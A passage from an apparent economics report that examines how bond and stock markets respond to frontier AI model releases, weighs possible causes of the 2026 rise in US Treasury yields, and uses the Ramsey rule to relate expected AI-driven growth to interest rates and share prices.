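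Investors have also turned down some AI deals. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI had planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but reduced its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion after interest was weaker than it expected. This suggests that investors are still paying attention to the price, which they would be less likely to do in a mania, though a sceptic could also see it as the beginning of the end of the boom.

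Stock prices could crash without the AI investment being wasted. In Caballero's model, a correction that comes late enough lowers share prices but leaves the AI capital in place. Shareholders who bought at the peak would lose money, but the capital would still raise workers' wages.

The best evidence for a bubble is how much the companies must earn before their equipment becomes obsolete. That is a reason to doubt that investors' high expectations for AI are right. But if AI shares are in a bubble, their prices still contain a large bet on AI, one larger than the evidence justifies.

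### High AI profits without explosive growth

Investors can bet on AI companies without betting on explosive growth. In Wachter and Wachter's scenario with no further booms, the AI sector's output rises 2.7-fold, but AI adds less than 0.8% a year to US growth. An increase that small would have little effect on interest rates, so investors could expect it and still buy long-term bonds at a real yield of about 3%.

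Anthropic's valuation does not require explosive growth either. Suppose its shareholders want a return of 8% a year after inflation, receive nothing for ten years, and then receive dividends that grow by 3% a year. For the company to be worth $1.5 trillion today, those dividends would have to start at about $160 billion a year. That would be an extraordinary amount for one company, but only about half a percent of current US GDP.

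AI companies could also earn large profits at the expense of workers or other companies. If workers receive $60 of every $100 of output and owners of capital receive $40, moving $5 from workers to owners raises the owners' income by 12.5% without any growth. Oliver Allen of Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated that AI-related sectors contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 2.5% average US growth in the first three quarters of 2025 (Fortune, 2026). In the following quarter, investment in computers and communications equipment rose 61%, while investment in most other equipment fell.

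Explosive growth would not guarantee high profits for AI companies. If many companies sold equally good AI, competition could push its price close to the cost of running it, and most of the gains would go to customers. Investors who expected this might pay little for AI shares even if they were confident the economy would grow by 30% a year.

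## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The level of a bond yield depends on inflation, government borrowing and many other things besides AI. Event studies partly get around this by looking only at how yields change around particular pieces of news. If yields tend to move in one direction when AI companies release new models, but not at other times, investors are probably reacting to AI. Unrelated news arrives on those days too, but its effects should largely cancel out over many releases.

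The most detailed event study of AI and bonds is by Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell. They found that long-term yields fall around model releases. Andrews had thought they might find growth expectations rising, which would push yields up, and called the result "very, very surprising" in MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*. (The article mistakenly describes this as a fall in bond prices.)

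### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and December 2025. On each date, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models. Andrews and Farboodi chose these four companies because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by which answers people prefer. The releases became more frequent, with one date in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

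The study measured how yields changed over the 15 trading days before and after a release, and over a longer window of 30 trading days, or about six weeks, on each side. On average, Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for the six weeks after the release. TIPS yields fell too. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 30-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

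Many of the windows overlap. The 16 short windows in 2025 contain a total of 496 trading days, about twice as many as the year itself, so a simple average counts some movements in yields more than once. For their main results, Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression that divides each day's change among the windows it belongs to. If a day comes three days after one release and ten days before another, the regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of the typical change three days after a release and the typical change ten days before one. Adding up the typical changes for every day in the window gives the effect of a typical release.

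This method assumes that all releases have similar effects, so GPT-4 counts the same as Grok 4.1. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that the method is imperfect but consider it better than ignoring the overlap.

### Whether chance could explain the falls

Bond yields move every day, so they will sometimes fall around 30 dates picked at random. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to find out how often chance would produce falls as large as the ones they saw.

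The permutation test measured how yields moved around 30 randomly chosen trading days, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, and repeated this for 5,000 random sets of days. Comparing the real movement with these gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a movement at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. For example, if yields fell more around the real releases than around 98% of the random sets, the p-value would be about 0.04, because the test also allows for unusually large rises. Economists usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and some treat values up to 0.1 as weak evidence.

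The permutation test assumes that a release was equally likely on any trading day of the year. But companies often release models in quick succession, perhaps in response to each other. OpenAI, xAI and Google all released models within a week in November 2025. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real release dates, and therefore their spacing, while shifting the whole history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. Each shift pairs the releases with yields from the wrong time. If releases affect yields, the fall should be unusually large when the yields are not shifted.

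The time-shift test assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi left out the eight releases after 7 July 2025. With only 22 dates left, the test is less likely to detect a real effect.

They applied these tests to 12 yields, those of Treasuries at seven maturities and TIPS at five. If the 12 tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck alone. Yields at different maturities move together, so the true chance is lower, but still too high to ignore. To correct for this, Andrews and Farboodi took the most extreme change among the 12 yields and compared it with the most extreme change in each random set or shift. The table gives the corrected p-values for all the releases and for two groups that they separated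 using forecasts of AI progress.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days each side | Permutation, 30 days each side | Time-shift, 15 days each side | Time-shift, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 after which forecasts moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 after which forecasts moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all 30 releases, only one of the four p-values is below 0.05. Because the authors tried two windows, they suggest doubling the smaller p-value to get a single number for each test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test. The evidence that yields fall around model releases in general is suggestive but not strong. The long window gives weaker results, as expected, because it includes more days when other news moved yields.

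### Good and bad news about AI progress

Some new models disappoint people, so Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from the website Metaculus to separate good news about the pace of AI progress from bad news. More than 1,900 people have forecast when a single AI system will be able to pass a demanding Turing test, perform a range of robotic tasks and do well on tests of knowledge. Andrews and Farboodi classified a release as faster-than-expected progress if the median forecast date moved earlier over the short window around it.

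Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases in this group. Doubling the smaller permutation p-value gives 0.014, which is fairly strong evidence. Yields did not change significantly at any maturity around the 13 releases after which the forecast moved later.

However, finding a significant effect in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ. A more direct test compares the releases' ranking by how far the forecast moved with their ranking by how far yields moved. In the short window, yields tended to fall most when the forecast shifted furthest towards an earlier date. The correlation was 0.61 for ten-year TIPS, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the corrected p-value for all the yields was 0.003. In the long window, the corrected p-value was 0.441.

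The value of 0.003 probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The test treats the 30 releases as independent observations, but some were only days apart. Google's release on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI's on 31 January have almost the same window, so the forecast and yields changed by almost the same amount around both. Grouping releases that came within three trading days of each other leaves 24 clusters, and many of their windows still overlap.

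Yields fell after good news but, oddly, did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "bad" releases may not have been bad news overall. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose around three of these 13 releases and fell around only one, with an average increase of 0.5 percentage points. The average increase around the other 17 releases was 1.3 points. This is weak support for their explanation, because the probability was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise after that.

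### Shares, corporate bonds and default insurance

The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price showed no clear pattern around either group of releases. We might expect share prices to rise around the 17 releases if faster AI progress were good news for business. Gains at some companies may have offset losses at others in the S&P 500, but that can't explain the result for Nvidia, whose chips several of the major AI companies use. However, Nvidia's share price is so volatile that a moderate response could easily go undetected.

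*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that the shares that had recently been most sensitive to AI use responded strongly around 29 releases of frontier models. This suggests that some stock investors change their expectations when a new model comes out, even if the index barely moves.

Corporate bond yields fell around the 17 releases, much as Treasury yields did, so the cause is probably not specific to government debt. Five-year credit default swaps on the US government, which pay out if it defaults, hardly changed in price. This counts against the idea that AI news lowers yields by making a default less likely, but it does not rule out the broader argument by Kung and colleagues, which relies mostly on lower inflation and a smaller term premium.

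### Results from shorter windows

The US Federal Reserve holds about eight policy meetings a year, or one every 31 trading days, so a short window includes about one meeting and a long window about two. Inflation reports, employment figures and Treasury auctions also fall inside the windows.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, reduced this problem by using windows of only three trading days, from the day before a release to the day after. They argue that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to interpret news quickly. Their 26 dates run to September 2025 and mostly match those of Andrews and Farboodi. Over the 75 trading days in these windows, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about one percentage point in total, and the ten-year TIPS yield fell by almost as much. Both declines are significant only at the 10%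 level.

Two other analyses also found that yields fell. In The Two Cents, Kung and colleagues report that the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of 0.066 percentage points over three days around 17 releases, and by 0.09 points over 15 days. In a commentary published by Advisor Perspectives (2026), the bond manager PIMCO looked at 43 release days since January 2023, including some for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It measured the real forward rate for a five-year loan starting in five years, which is the rate that today's bond prices imply for that loan. This rate fell by about one percentage point in total on the release days. It rose by about one point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days combined.

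| Analysis | Releases | Trading days per window | Average fall per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | 30 | 61 | More than 0.1 points at some maturities |
| The Two Cents | 17 | 3 | 0.066 points, ten-year Treasury |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | 26 | 3 | About 0.04 points, ten-year Treasury |
| Advisor Perspectives | 43 | 1 | About 0.02 points, five-year real rate in five years' time |

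The analyses share many of the same release dates, so their results are not independent confirmations. The results do show that the falls don't come only from the weeks on either side of a release, when other news has more time to affect yields.

But yields also fell around Fed meetings, which had nothing to do with AI. Christensen and Rudebusch found that between January 2020 and September 2025, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by an average of about 0.010 points a day in three-day windows around Fed meetings, compared with 0.013 points around AI releases. A fall of this size can therefore appear around a set of dates for reasons that researchers don't understand, so the AI result calls for caution too.

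### Leaks, other news and the choice of dates

In the study by Andrews and Farboodi, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Leaks might explain this, since some people see new models early. The research organisation METR received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 before its release. If investors learned about a model before the window began, the study would underestimate the effect. But yields would also start falling early if the cause had nothing to do with the release, so the timing alone isn't enough to tell leaks from coincidence.

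To check for other causes, Andrews and Farboodi added controls to the regression for surprising economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news. They also replaced the random dates in the permutation test with the dates of Fed meetings, technology conferences, inflation and employment reports, retail sales figures and Treasury auctions. The fall in long-term bond yields around the 17 releases remained significant in every case. These regular events are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the checks can't cover irregular events, such as a bank failure.

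One of the most important dates in the sample, 14 March 2023, has this problem. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude model that day, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Leaving out this date, or any other single date, gives similar results. With two or three dates left out at a time, yields still fell around the remaining good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. The falls also appear in each of three separate periods (up to the end of 2023, in 2024, and in 2025).

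Researchers also have to decide what counts as a release. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), the first version of the study, dated xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, while the 2026 version uses 15 May. The 2026 version also replaced the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 with its preview in September, and moved Google's Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025. Christensen and Rudebusch later restored the December date for Gemini 2.0, citing Google's own records. Each choice is defensible or easy to correct, but with so few releases, small changes like these can move a p-value across 0.05.

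### Open and closed models

All the models in the main sample are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the model's parameters to itself and sells access. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it on their own computers. Andrews and Farboodi report that the economist Daniel Björkegren extended the first version of the study to open-weight models and found that yields fall around closed-weight releases but rise around open-weight ones.

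This is hard to reconcile with the idea that all AI progress lowers yields. One possible explanation is that open-weight models let many more companies build AI products, so more of them want to borrow and invest, which pushes interest rates up. But open-weight models also differ from closed ones in who makes them and how advanced they are, so the cause is hard to identify. The more ways researchers divide a small sample, the more likely they are to find a striking difference by chance.

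Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open-weight at the time. Across the resulting 44 dates, yields still fell around releases that brought forecasts forward, but the result was less statistically significant, as we would expect if open-weight releases had a weaker or opposite effect.

### The reading in which investors expect less growth

Taken literally, the Ramsey rule implies that investors became more pessimistic about growth when new models came out, or less worried about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi used a version of the rule to estimate by how much. Here g and σ have the same meanings as before, while δ is the yearly chance of any extreme outcome that would make money worthless, whether extinction or unlimited abundance. The rule then gives

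change in real rate = (change in g) / σ + change in δ

They applied this to forward rates for lending that starts in ten years, to measure AI's long-run effects. These rates, as measured by TIPS prices, fell by about 0.098 percentage points around a typical release, compared with other dates. Only 1.3% of the random sets of dates produced a larger fall.

If expected growth did not change, the fall in yields would mean that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.098 points. The fall could also come entirely from expected growth, which would have dropped by 0.049 points a year with σ at 0.5, or from a mixture of the two.

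A fall in the chance of extinction can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the chance of extinction before a bond's payment date falls from 10% to 9%. A Treasury bond and a TIPS with that payment date would both gain about 1.1% in value, so the ratio of their prices would stay the same. But Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary Treasuries gained more than TIPS, at least for maturities of nine years or longer. Investors probably also came to expect lower inflation in the long run.

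Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower rates. Because growth compounds, doubt about the long-run growth rate matters more for payments further in the future, so it should lower the most distant forward rates most. Forward rates actually fell by nearly the same amount at every horizon. This counts against a general increase in uncertainty, but the calculation treats the economy as a single household, so it can't show whether workers are saving more because they fear for their jobs.

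The estimates become implausible when added up over all 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2% to about 0.5%. Yet the median respondent in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of 2.5%. Alternatively, the perceived yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points, so investors would have had to put it at 2.93% or more in November 2022. Few investors had given AI much thought by then, but that figure implies they saw at least a 45% chance of one of these outcomes between 10 and 30 years ahead.

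In the first version, Andrews and Farboodi estimated from 15 releases that the chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.132 points, and wrote that new AI models may have made investors more pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. The abstract of the September 2025 version, by then called *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, still gave this interpretation. By July 2026 they had moved the calculation to an appendix and called its assumptions implausible. They now treat greater pessimism as one of several explanations, alongside economic models in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth.

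Part of the fall may have nothing to do with expected interest rates. Using a Federal Reserve model, PIMCO attributed about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller term premium. Across Christensen and Rudebusch's windows, the real rate for a five-year loan starting in five years fell by a total of 0.63 percentage points, but they estimate that expected short-term rates for those years fell by only 0.23 to 0.35 points. If these estimates are right, the simple calculation exaggerates how far investors lowered their growth forecasts, if they lowered them at all.

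### Attention to AI and the direction of beliefs

If bond investors had never thought about AI's effect on the economy, yields should not respond to new models. The falls in yields are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the view that investors have overlooked AI, particularly because the falls are largest when forecasters bring forward their predictions. The evidence is only moderate because the results depend heavily on the window and the dates. Andrews and Farboodi also found no unusual change in Treasury trading around the releases. Prices can change without much trading if most investors revise their views in the same direction, but heavier trading would have been a clearer sign that they were paying attention.

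Investors could also be responding to AI without thinking about explosive growth. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, has argued that AI will hold inflation down by making the economy more productive. An investor who expects the Fed to keep interest rates lower for this reason would buy bonds after an impressive release, even if they expected growth of only 2% or 3%.

Event studies measure changes in beliefs, so they can't show how likely investors thought explosive growth was before a release. A yield might fall from 2.7% to 2.6% whether investors had put that chance at 1% or 20%. The fall alone also can't show whether they became more or less optimistic about growth. It would help to know who buys bonds after a release, or how investors' growth forecasts change. Christensen and Rudebusch checked saving rates and professional forecasters' inflation expectations, but found no support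 there for any of the main explanations.

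## Whether AI explains the rise in long-term yields in 2026

Yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, but they rose for much of 2026. The ten-year Treasury yield rose from 3.961% at the close on 27 February, its lowest of the year, to 5.310% at the close on 5 October, according to Morningstar's *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 4.845%* (2026). The 30-year yield rose from 4.632% to 5.664% over the same period. Some analysts think investors were starting to expect faster growth from AI, while others blame government borrowing or the Federal Reserve.

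### From the February low to December

The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026) gives slightly higher peaks of 5.34% and 5.69%, the highest since 2002. Yields probably reached these levels during a trading day and fell before the close. Official yields would miss such a peak because they come from price quotes collected at about 3:30 pm, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Daily Treasury Rates* (2026). Morningstar's closing figures were within 0.01 percentage points of the official ones on 23 November, so the official peaks were probably close to 5.31% and 5.66%.

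| | 10-year yield | 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 4.15% | 4.83% |
| 27 February | 3.96% | 4.63% |
| 5 October | 5.31% | 5.66% |
| 3 November | 4.95% | 5.32% |
| 16 November | 5.12% | 5.46% |
| 23 November | 4.92% | 5.29% |
| 3 December | 5.08% | – |

The first three rows use closing yields from Morningstar. The November rows use official figures reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Treasury Yields Ease as 10-Year Rate Stands at 4.9167%* (2026) and *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.20 point over the week* (2026). The December figure comes from Lange.

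The size of the rise depends on the starting date. By 3 December, the ten-year yield was 1.12 percentage points above its February low but only 0.93 points above its level at the end of 2025. During February, the 30-year yield fell from 4.90% to 4.64%, according to Convex Trade's *30Y Treasury Yield in 2026* (2026). Citrini's memo about AI destroying jobs came out that month, so part of the later rise may have reversed a fall caused by fears about AI.

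Most of the rise was in real yields. *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) found this by comparing ordinary ten-year Treasuries with TIPS from 27 February to late September. The ten-year TIPS yield averaged 2.04% in May and 2.78% in October, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), and had reached 2.95% by 3 December. The 30-year TIPS yield averaged 2.52% in February, according to FRED, and was 3.28% on 2 December.

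### How AI could raise yields

If investors expect AI to make people richer, the Ramsey rule implies that they will save less and real yields will rise. Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan Private Bank, suggested in August that this might be happening (Yasmin 2026, *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*). Manoukian described it as a more positive interpretation that was getting less attention than inflation and government debt, but did not estimate how much of the rise it explained.

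AI companies also borrow to build data centres, and investors may demand higher yields to buy the extra bonds. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025, according to *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026). This borrowing could raise yields even if nobody expects faster economic growth.

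Bond sales understate how much long-term debt the AI boom creates. A company can take out a variable-rate loan, then enter an interest-rate swap in which it pays an investor a fixed rate for ten years and receives a variable rate in return. The investor receives fixed payments, much as they would from a ten-year bond, and may want fewer Treasuries. Srini Ramaswamy estimated that swaps by technology borrowers were equivalent to about $50 billion of ten-year debt in the last quarter of 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). By comparison, the Treasury sold $540 billion of ten-year notes over a year.

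De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls write in *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates* that AI companies may also crowd banks out of the bond market. Banks often use swaps to turn their fixed-rate bonds into variable-rate debt, so they add little to the supply of long-term fixed payments. AI companies usually keep the fixed rate. If AI companies' bonds replace those of banks, investors have more long-term fixed-rate debt to absorb even if total corporate borrowing stays the same.

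But AI companies' bonds are not perfect substitutes for Treasuries. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that the yields on these bonds have risen relative to safe rates as the companies have borrowed more. Investors increasingly treat the bonds as ordinary corporate debt, so they compete less directly with Treasuries. The higher borrowing cost may also discourage the companies from borrowing more.

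Finally, building data centres could raise inflation, and therefore ordinary bond yields, by increasing demand for electricity, equipment and construction workers. Ng argues in *Why duration still offers value in an investment-led expansion* that productivity gains and the global spread of construction may limit the effect on US prices.

Any of these explanations could account for a rise in real yields, as could government deficits or Fed policy. To tell them apart, we need to look at the two main parts of a real yield: the short-term rates investors expect over the bond's life, and the term premium.

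| Explanation | Expected short-term rates | Term premium | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster growth from AI | Higher | Little change | Little change |
| Borrowing by AI companies | Perhaps higher | Higher | Little change |
| Inflation from data-centre construction | Higher | Perhaps higher | Higher |
| Government deficits | Perhaps higher | Higher | Perhaps higher |
| Tighter Fed policy for other reasons | Higher | Little change | Little change or lower |

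### The Fed and the term premium

Expected inflation seems to have changed little. Robertson reported in August that it had been broadly steady despite the conflict with Iran, and Chinn's comparison suggests the same. Investors were therefore probably not demanding much extra yield to cover inflation over the next decade. But inflation can also raise real yields if investors expect the Fed to respond by raising interest rates faster than prices rise.

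By 1 December, traders had fully priced in a rate increase at the Fed's 9 December meeting, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026) reports that they expected at least three increases by the end of 2027. Oil cost almost $96 a barrel at the time, so the Fed had a reason unrelated to data centres to worry about inflation.

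PIMCO concluded in June that expected Fed policy explained far more of the rise in long-term yields since late February than AI borrowing did. It attributed only 0.13 percentage points of the rise to a higher term premium. PIMCO expects AI borrowing to push yields up more later, but gradually. In June, the average duration of the bonds in two major US indices was still well below its post-pandemic peak, so investors had not yet had to absorb an unusual amount of long-term debt.

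This is good evidence against AI borrowing as the main cause of the early part of the rise. It is weaker evidence against growth expectations, because investors who thought AI would make the economy grow faster would also expect the Fed to set higher interest rates. PIMCO's method can't separate that explanation from one based on Fed policy alone. The ten-year TIPS yield rose another 0.6 points between June and October, after PIMCO had published its analysis.

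A rough calculation suggests that a few Fed rate increases can't explain the whole rise. If investors only expected the Fed to raise rates for two or three years, the rate on lending that starts in 2036 should hardly change. But the rate on 20-year lending that starts in ten years, calculated from the ten-year and 30-year yields, rose from about 5.3% on 27 February to 6.1% on 5 October. Investors must have come to expect higher rates far into the future, or to want more compensation for holding long bonds.

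News reports from the autumn are consistent with a mixture of causes. *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher* (Phillips, 2026) describes a jump in yields in late September after a strong early report on the economy, as one would expect if investors were worried about inflation and the Fed. But yields also rose in early October after a weak jobs report, according to *Global Bond Selloff Pushes U.S. Treasury Yields to 24-Year Highs* (Duprey, 2026). A weak report should have lowered expectations of both growth and Fed rate increases, so that rise is easier to explain by the supply of debt or a higher term premium.

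Goldman Sachs' trading desk also blamed supply. In a note quoted by Pound Sterling Live, it pointed out that short-term bonds had done better than long-term ones even though government deficits and AI spending were adding to the debt investors had to buy. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) quotes a strategist at the bank CIBC who had been waiting more than a month for the high yields to attract large buyers and had seen none. Policy uncertainty may also have added to the term premium. A speaker in CFR's *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* mentioned the Fed's limited communication under Warsh and an unusual Treasury announcement about managing long-term rates.

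### ING's estimate of AI's share

Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and most of the rest to inflation and government deficits, according to The News International. They thought about 70% of AI's effect came from expectations of higher productivity and about 25% from corporate borrowing.

Applied to the increase of 1.35 percentage points in the ten-year yield between 27 February and 5 October, these shares give the following contributions.

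| Cause | Contribution to the ten-year yield |
|---|---|
| Expected productivity gains from AI | 0.19 points |
| Borrowing by AI companies | 0.07 points |
| Other effects of AI | 0.01 points |
| Everything else | 1.08 points |

The News International does not describe how ING calculated the share of the rise it attributes to each cause. These shares are more useful as informed guesses than as measurements, especially the split between productivity and borrowing, since both would raise real yields.

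ING also compared 2026 with the dot-com boom, when the ten-year real yield reached 4%. The yield was about 2.9% when ING wrote, even though ING considered the case for a productivity boom arguably stronger than during the dot-com years. One could conclude that investors still expect less from AI than they did from the internet. Their expectations for AI may be even lower than the yield implies, because government borrowing probably accounts for some of the 2.9%. The US had a deficit of around 6% of GDP in 2026, compared with a budget surplus at the end of the 1990s.

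The event studies also challenge ING's reading, because they found that yields fell around model releases. Perhaps investors learn more about growth from companies' spending and economic data than from model releases. Alternatively, AI may have held yields down in 2026, and they would have risen further without it.

### Saving data and the deficit

In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, the economist Robin Brooks (2026) argues that the government deficit is the main cause of the rise in yields. He uses an accounting identity. A country's current account balance, which is roughly what it lends to the rest of the world minus what it borrows, equals the combined net saving of its households, companies, financial firms and government. For example, if households save 2% of GDP more than they invest, companies save 1% more, financial firms break even, and the government borrows 6%, the country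 must borrow 3% of GDP from abroad.

During the technology boom of the early 2000s, US companies outside finance switched from net saving to net borrowing. For a few years, their borrowing accounted for the entire current account deficit. By contrast, Brooks found that these companies were still net savers in the first quarter of 2026, while the government was borrowing heavily.

This shows that the government was a much larger net borrower than companies when yields began to rise, but not what caused the rise. In the example above, if companies' saving had fallen from 3% of GDP to 1%, that would have reduced available saving by as much as a two-point increase in the government deficit, even though companies were still net savers. To explain the rise in yields, we need to know how each sector's saving changed and how investors expected it to change.

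Brooks's data also end in March, before most of the rise in yields, which came while AI companies were issuing bonds at roughly three times the previous year's pace. A deficit that was already large can't by itself explain the rise unless investors expected it to grow or became less willing to finance it. The data are also weak evidence about expected growth, because investors can sell bonds in anticipation of a productivity boom years before it appears in the national accounts.

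Yields also rose in other countries. Robertson reports that ten-year real yields in Britain and Germany were around their highest in more than a decade. This makes a purely American explanation, such as the US deficit or US data centres, less likely, although US borrowing can raise yields elsewhere because investors move money between countries. An investor quoted in Robertson's article thought defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI in Europe.

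### Two sell-offs in AI investments

If optimism about AI was keeping yields high, yields should fall when investors become more pessimistic about AI. The evidence from two episodes in autumn 2026 seems to conflict.

On 15 October, the ten-year yield fell by 0.09 percentage points to 5.10%, and the 30-year yield fell by 0.10 points to 5.43%. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributes this to doubts about whether the AI investment boom could continue. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power for AI, had dropped below 80 cents on the dollar that week, and debt that financed large data-centre projects had also fallen sharply in price. The research firm Gartner estimated that data-centre operators would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn healthy returns, but projected only $3.6 trillion.

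Yields fell even though two inflation reports had just come in higher than expected, which would normally push yields up. This suggests that AI matters to bond investors. But Yardeni's explanation, that investors were expecting slower growth, is only one possibility. They may instead have expected AI companies to issue fewer bonds, or they may have moved money from risky assets to safe ones. Even if Yardeni is right, slower growth here means less spending on data centres over the next few years. Investors could worry about that without having expected AI to transform the economy.

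Brooks argued the opposite in a post called *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*. When AI shares sold off in early November, yields did not fall with them, and Brooks took this as a sign that deficits were keeping yields up.

The ten-year yield fell briefly, from a close of about 4.93% at the end of October to no higher than 4.845% on 5 November, judging by Morningstar's later comparisons. The 30-year yield hardly moved at first, which fits Brooks's account better. Yields then rose. The ten-year TIPS yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.91% a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026) attributes that week's rise to inflation data and comments from the Fed that pointed to higher interest rates.

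Technology shares kept falling, and investors began buying Treasuries for safety. The ten-year yield fell by 0.23 percentage points in the week to 20 November (EconoTimes, *US 10-year Treasury yield falls 0.23 percentage point in week*, 2026). Someone looking only at that week would conclude that yields and AI shares were falling together.

A longer comparison is no more decisive, because the result depends on the start date. Between 22 October and 23 November, the ten-year yield fell by 0.04 percentage points and the 30-year yield did not change. Starting one day earlier gives a fall of 0.21 points in the ten-year yield, because it fell by 0.17 points on 22 October.

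Inflation news in early November weakens Brooks's argument. It could have raised yields while doubts about AI lowered them, so AI could have had a large effect even though yields stayed the same. The October fall is better evidence, because the inflation news that day should have pushed yields in the other direction. It still doesn't show how much AI contributed to the rise since February, because investors may respond strongly to a sudden scare about a risk that had little effect on yields before.

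### How the rise compares with explosive growth

The 30-year real yield rose by 0.76 percentage points between its February average and 2 December. It would have risen by at least 13 points if investors had become certain that explosive growth would begin after 15 years.

A smaller probability of explosive growth is harder to rule out. By the method used earlier, if expectations of AI-driven growth had caused the entire rise in yields, investors would have raised their probability of a boom within 30 years from zero to about 20%. If ING's breakdown is right, those expectations caused only about 14% of the rise, and the probability would be about 3%.

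Investors may not have been thinking about explosive growth. ING's breakdown attributes 0.19 points of the 1.35-point rise in the ten-year yield to expected productivity gains. With σ = 1, that would mean investors expected growth to be 0.19 points a year faster, for example 2.2% instead of 2.0%. Even if faster expected growth explained the whole rise, they would expect about 3.4% a year. That would be a very good decade for the US economy, but still slower growth than Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

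Ten-year yields rose more than 30-year yields, as we would expect if investors thought an early boom was becoming more likely. The ten-year TIPS yield rose 0.9 percentage points between May and early December, while the 30-year yield rose 0.6 percentage points between April and early December. But expected Fed rate increases would produce the same pattern. The ten-year TIPS yield also remained about 0.3 percentage points below the 30-year yield, whereas a substantial chance of a boom within a few years should push it above the 30-year yield.

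## Why faster growth can raise or lower share prices

Faster growth from AI would probably raise companies' dividends, but also the rate at which investors discount them. Whether share prices rise or fall depends on which effect is stronger, and on how much of the extra income goes to people who own shares today.

### Larger dividends and a higher discount rate

A share whose dividends grow at a constant rate is worth D / (r − g). Suppose that dividends grow as fast as the economy, and leave out risk, so that investors discount them at the safe real interest rate. The Ramsey rule gives that rate as ρ + g/σ. Subtracting g leaves

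r − g = ρ + (1/σ − 1)g

The price-dividend ratio is 1 divided by r − g. Faster growth therefore lowers the ratio if σ is below 1 and raises it if σ is above 1. The table shows what happens when expected growth rises permanently from 2% to 5% a year, with ρ at 2%.

| σ | Discount rate, r | r − g | Price-dividend ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% → 12% | 4% → 7% | 25 → 14 |
| 1 | 4% → 7% | 2% → 2% | 50 → 50 |
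| 1.5 | 3.3% → 5.3% | 1.3% → 0.3% | 75 → 300 |

When σ is 0.5, people strongly prefer to keep their spending even, so only a much higher interest rate will persuade them to keep saving before a boom. The discount rate rises by six percentage points while dividend growth rises by three, so share prices immediately fall by 43%. Prices then grow by 5% a year instead of 2%, but take about 19 years to reach the level they would have been at without the boom.

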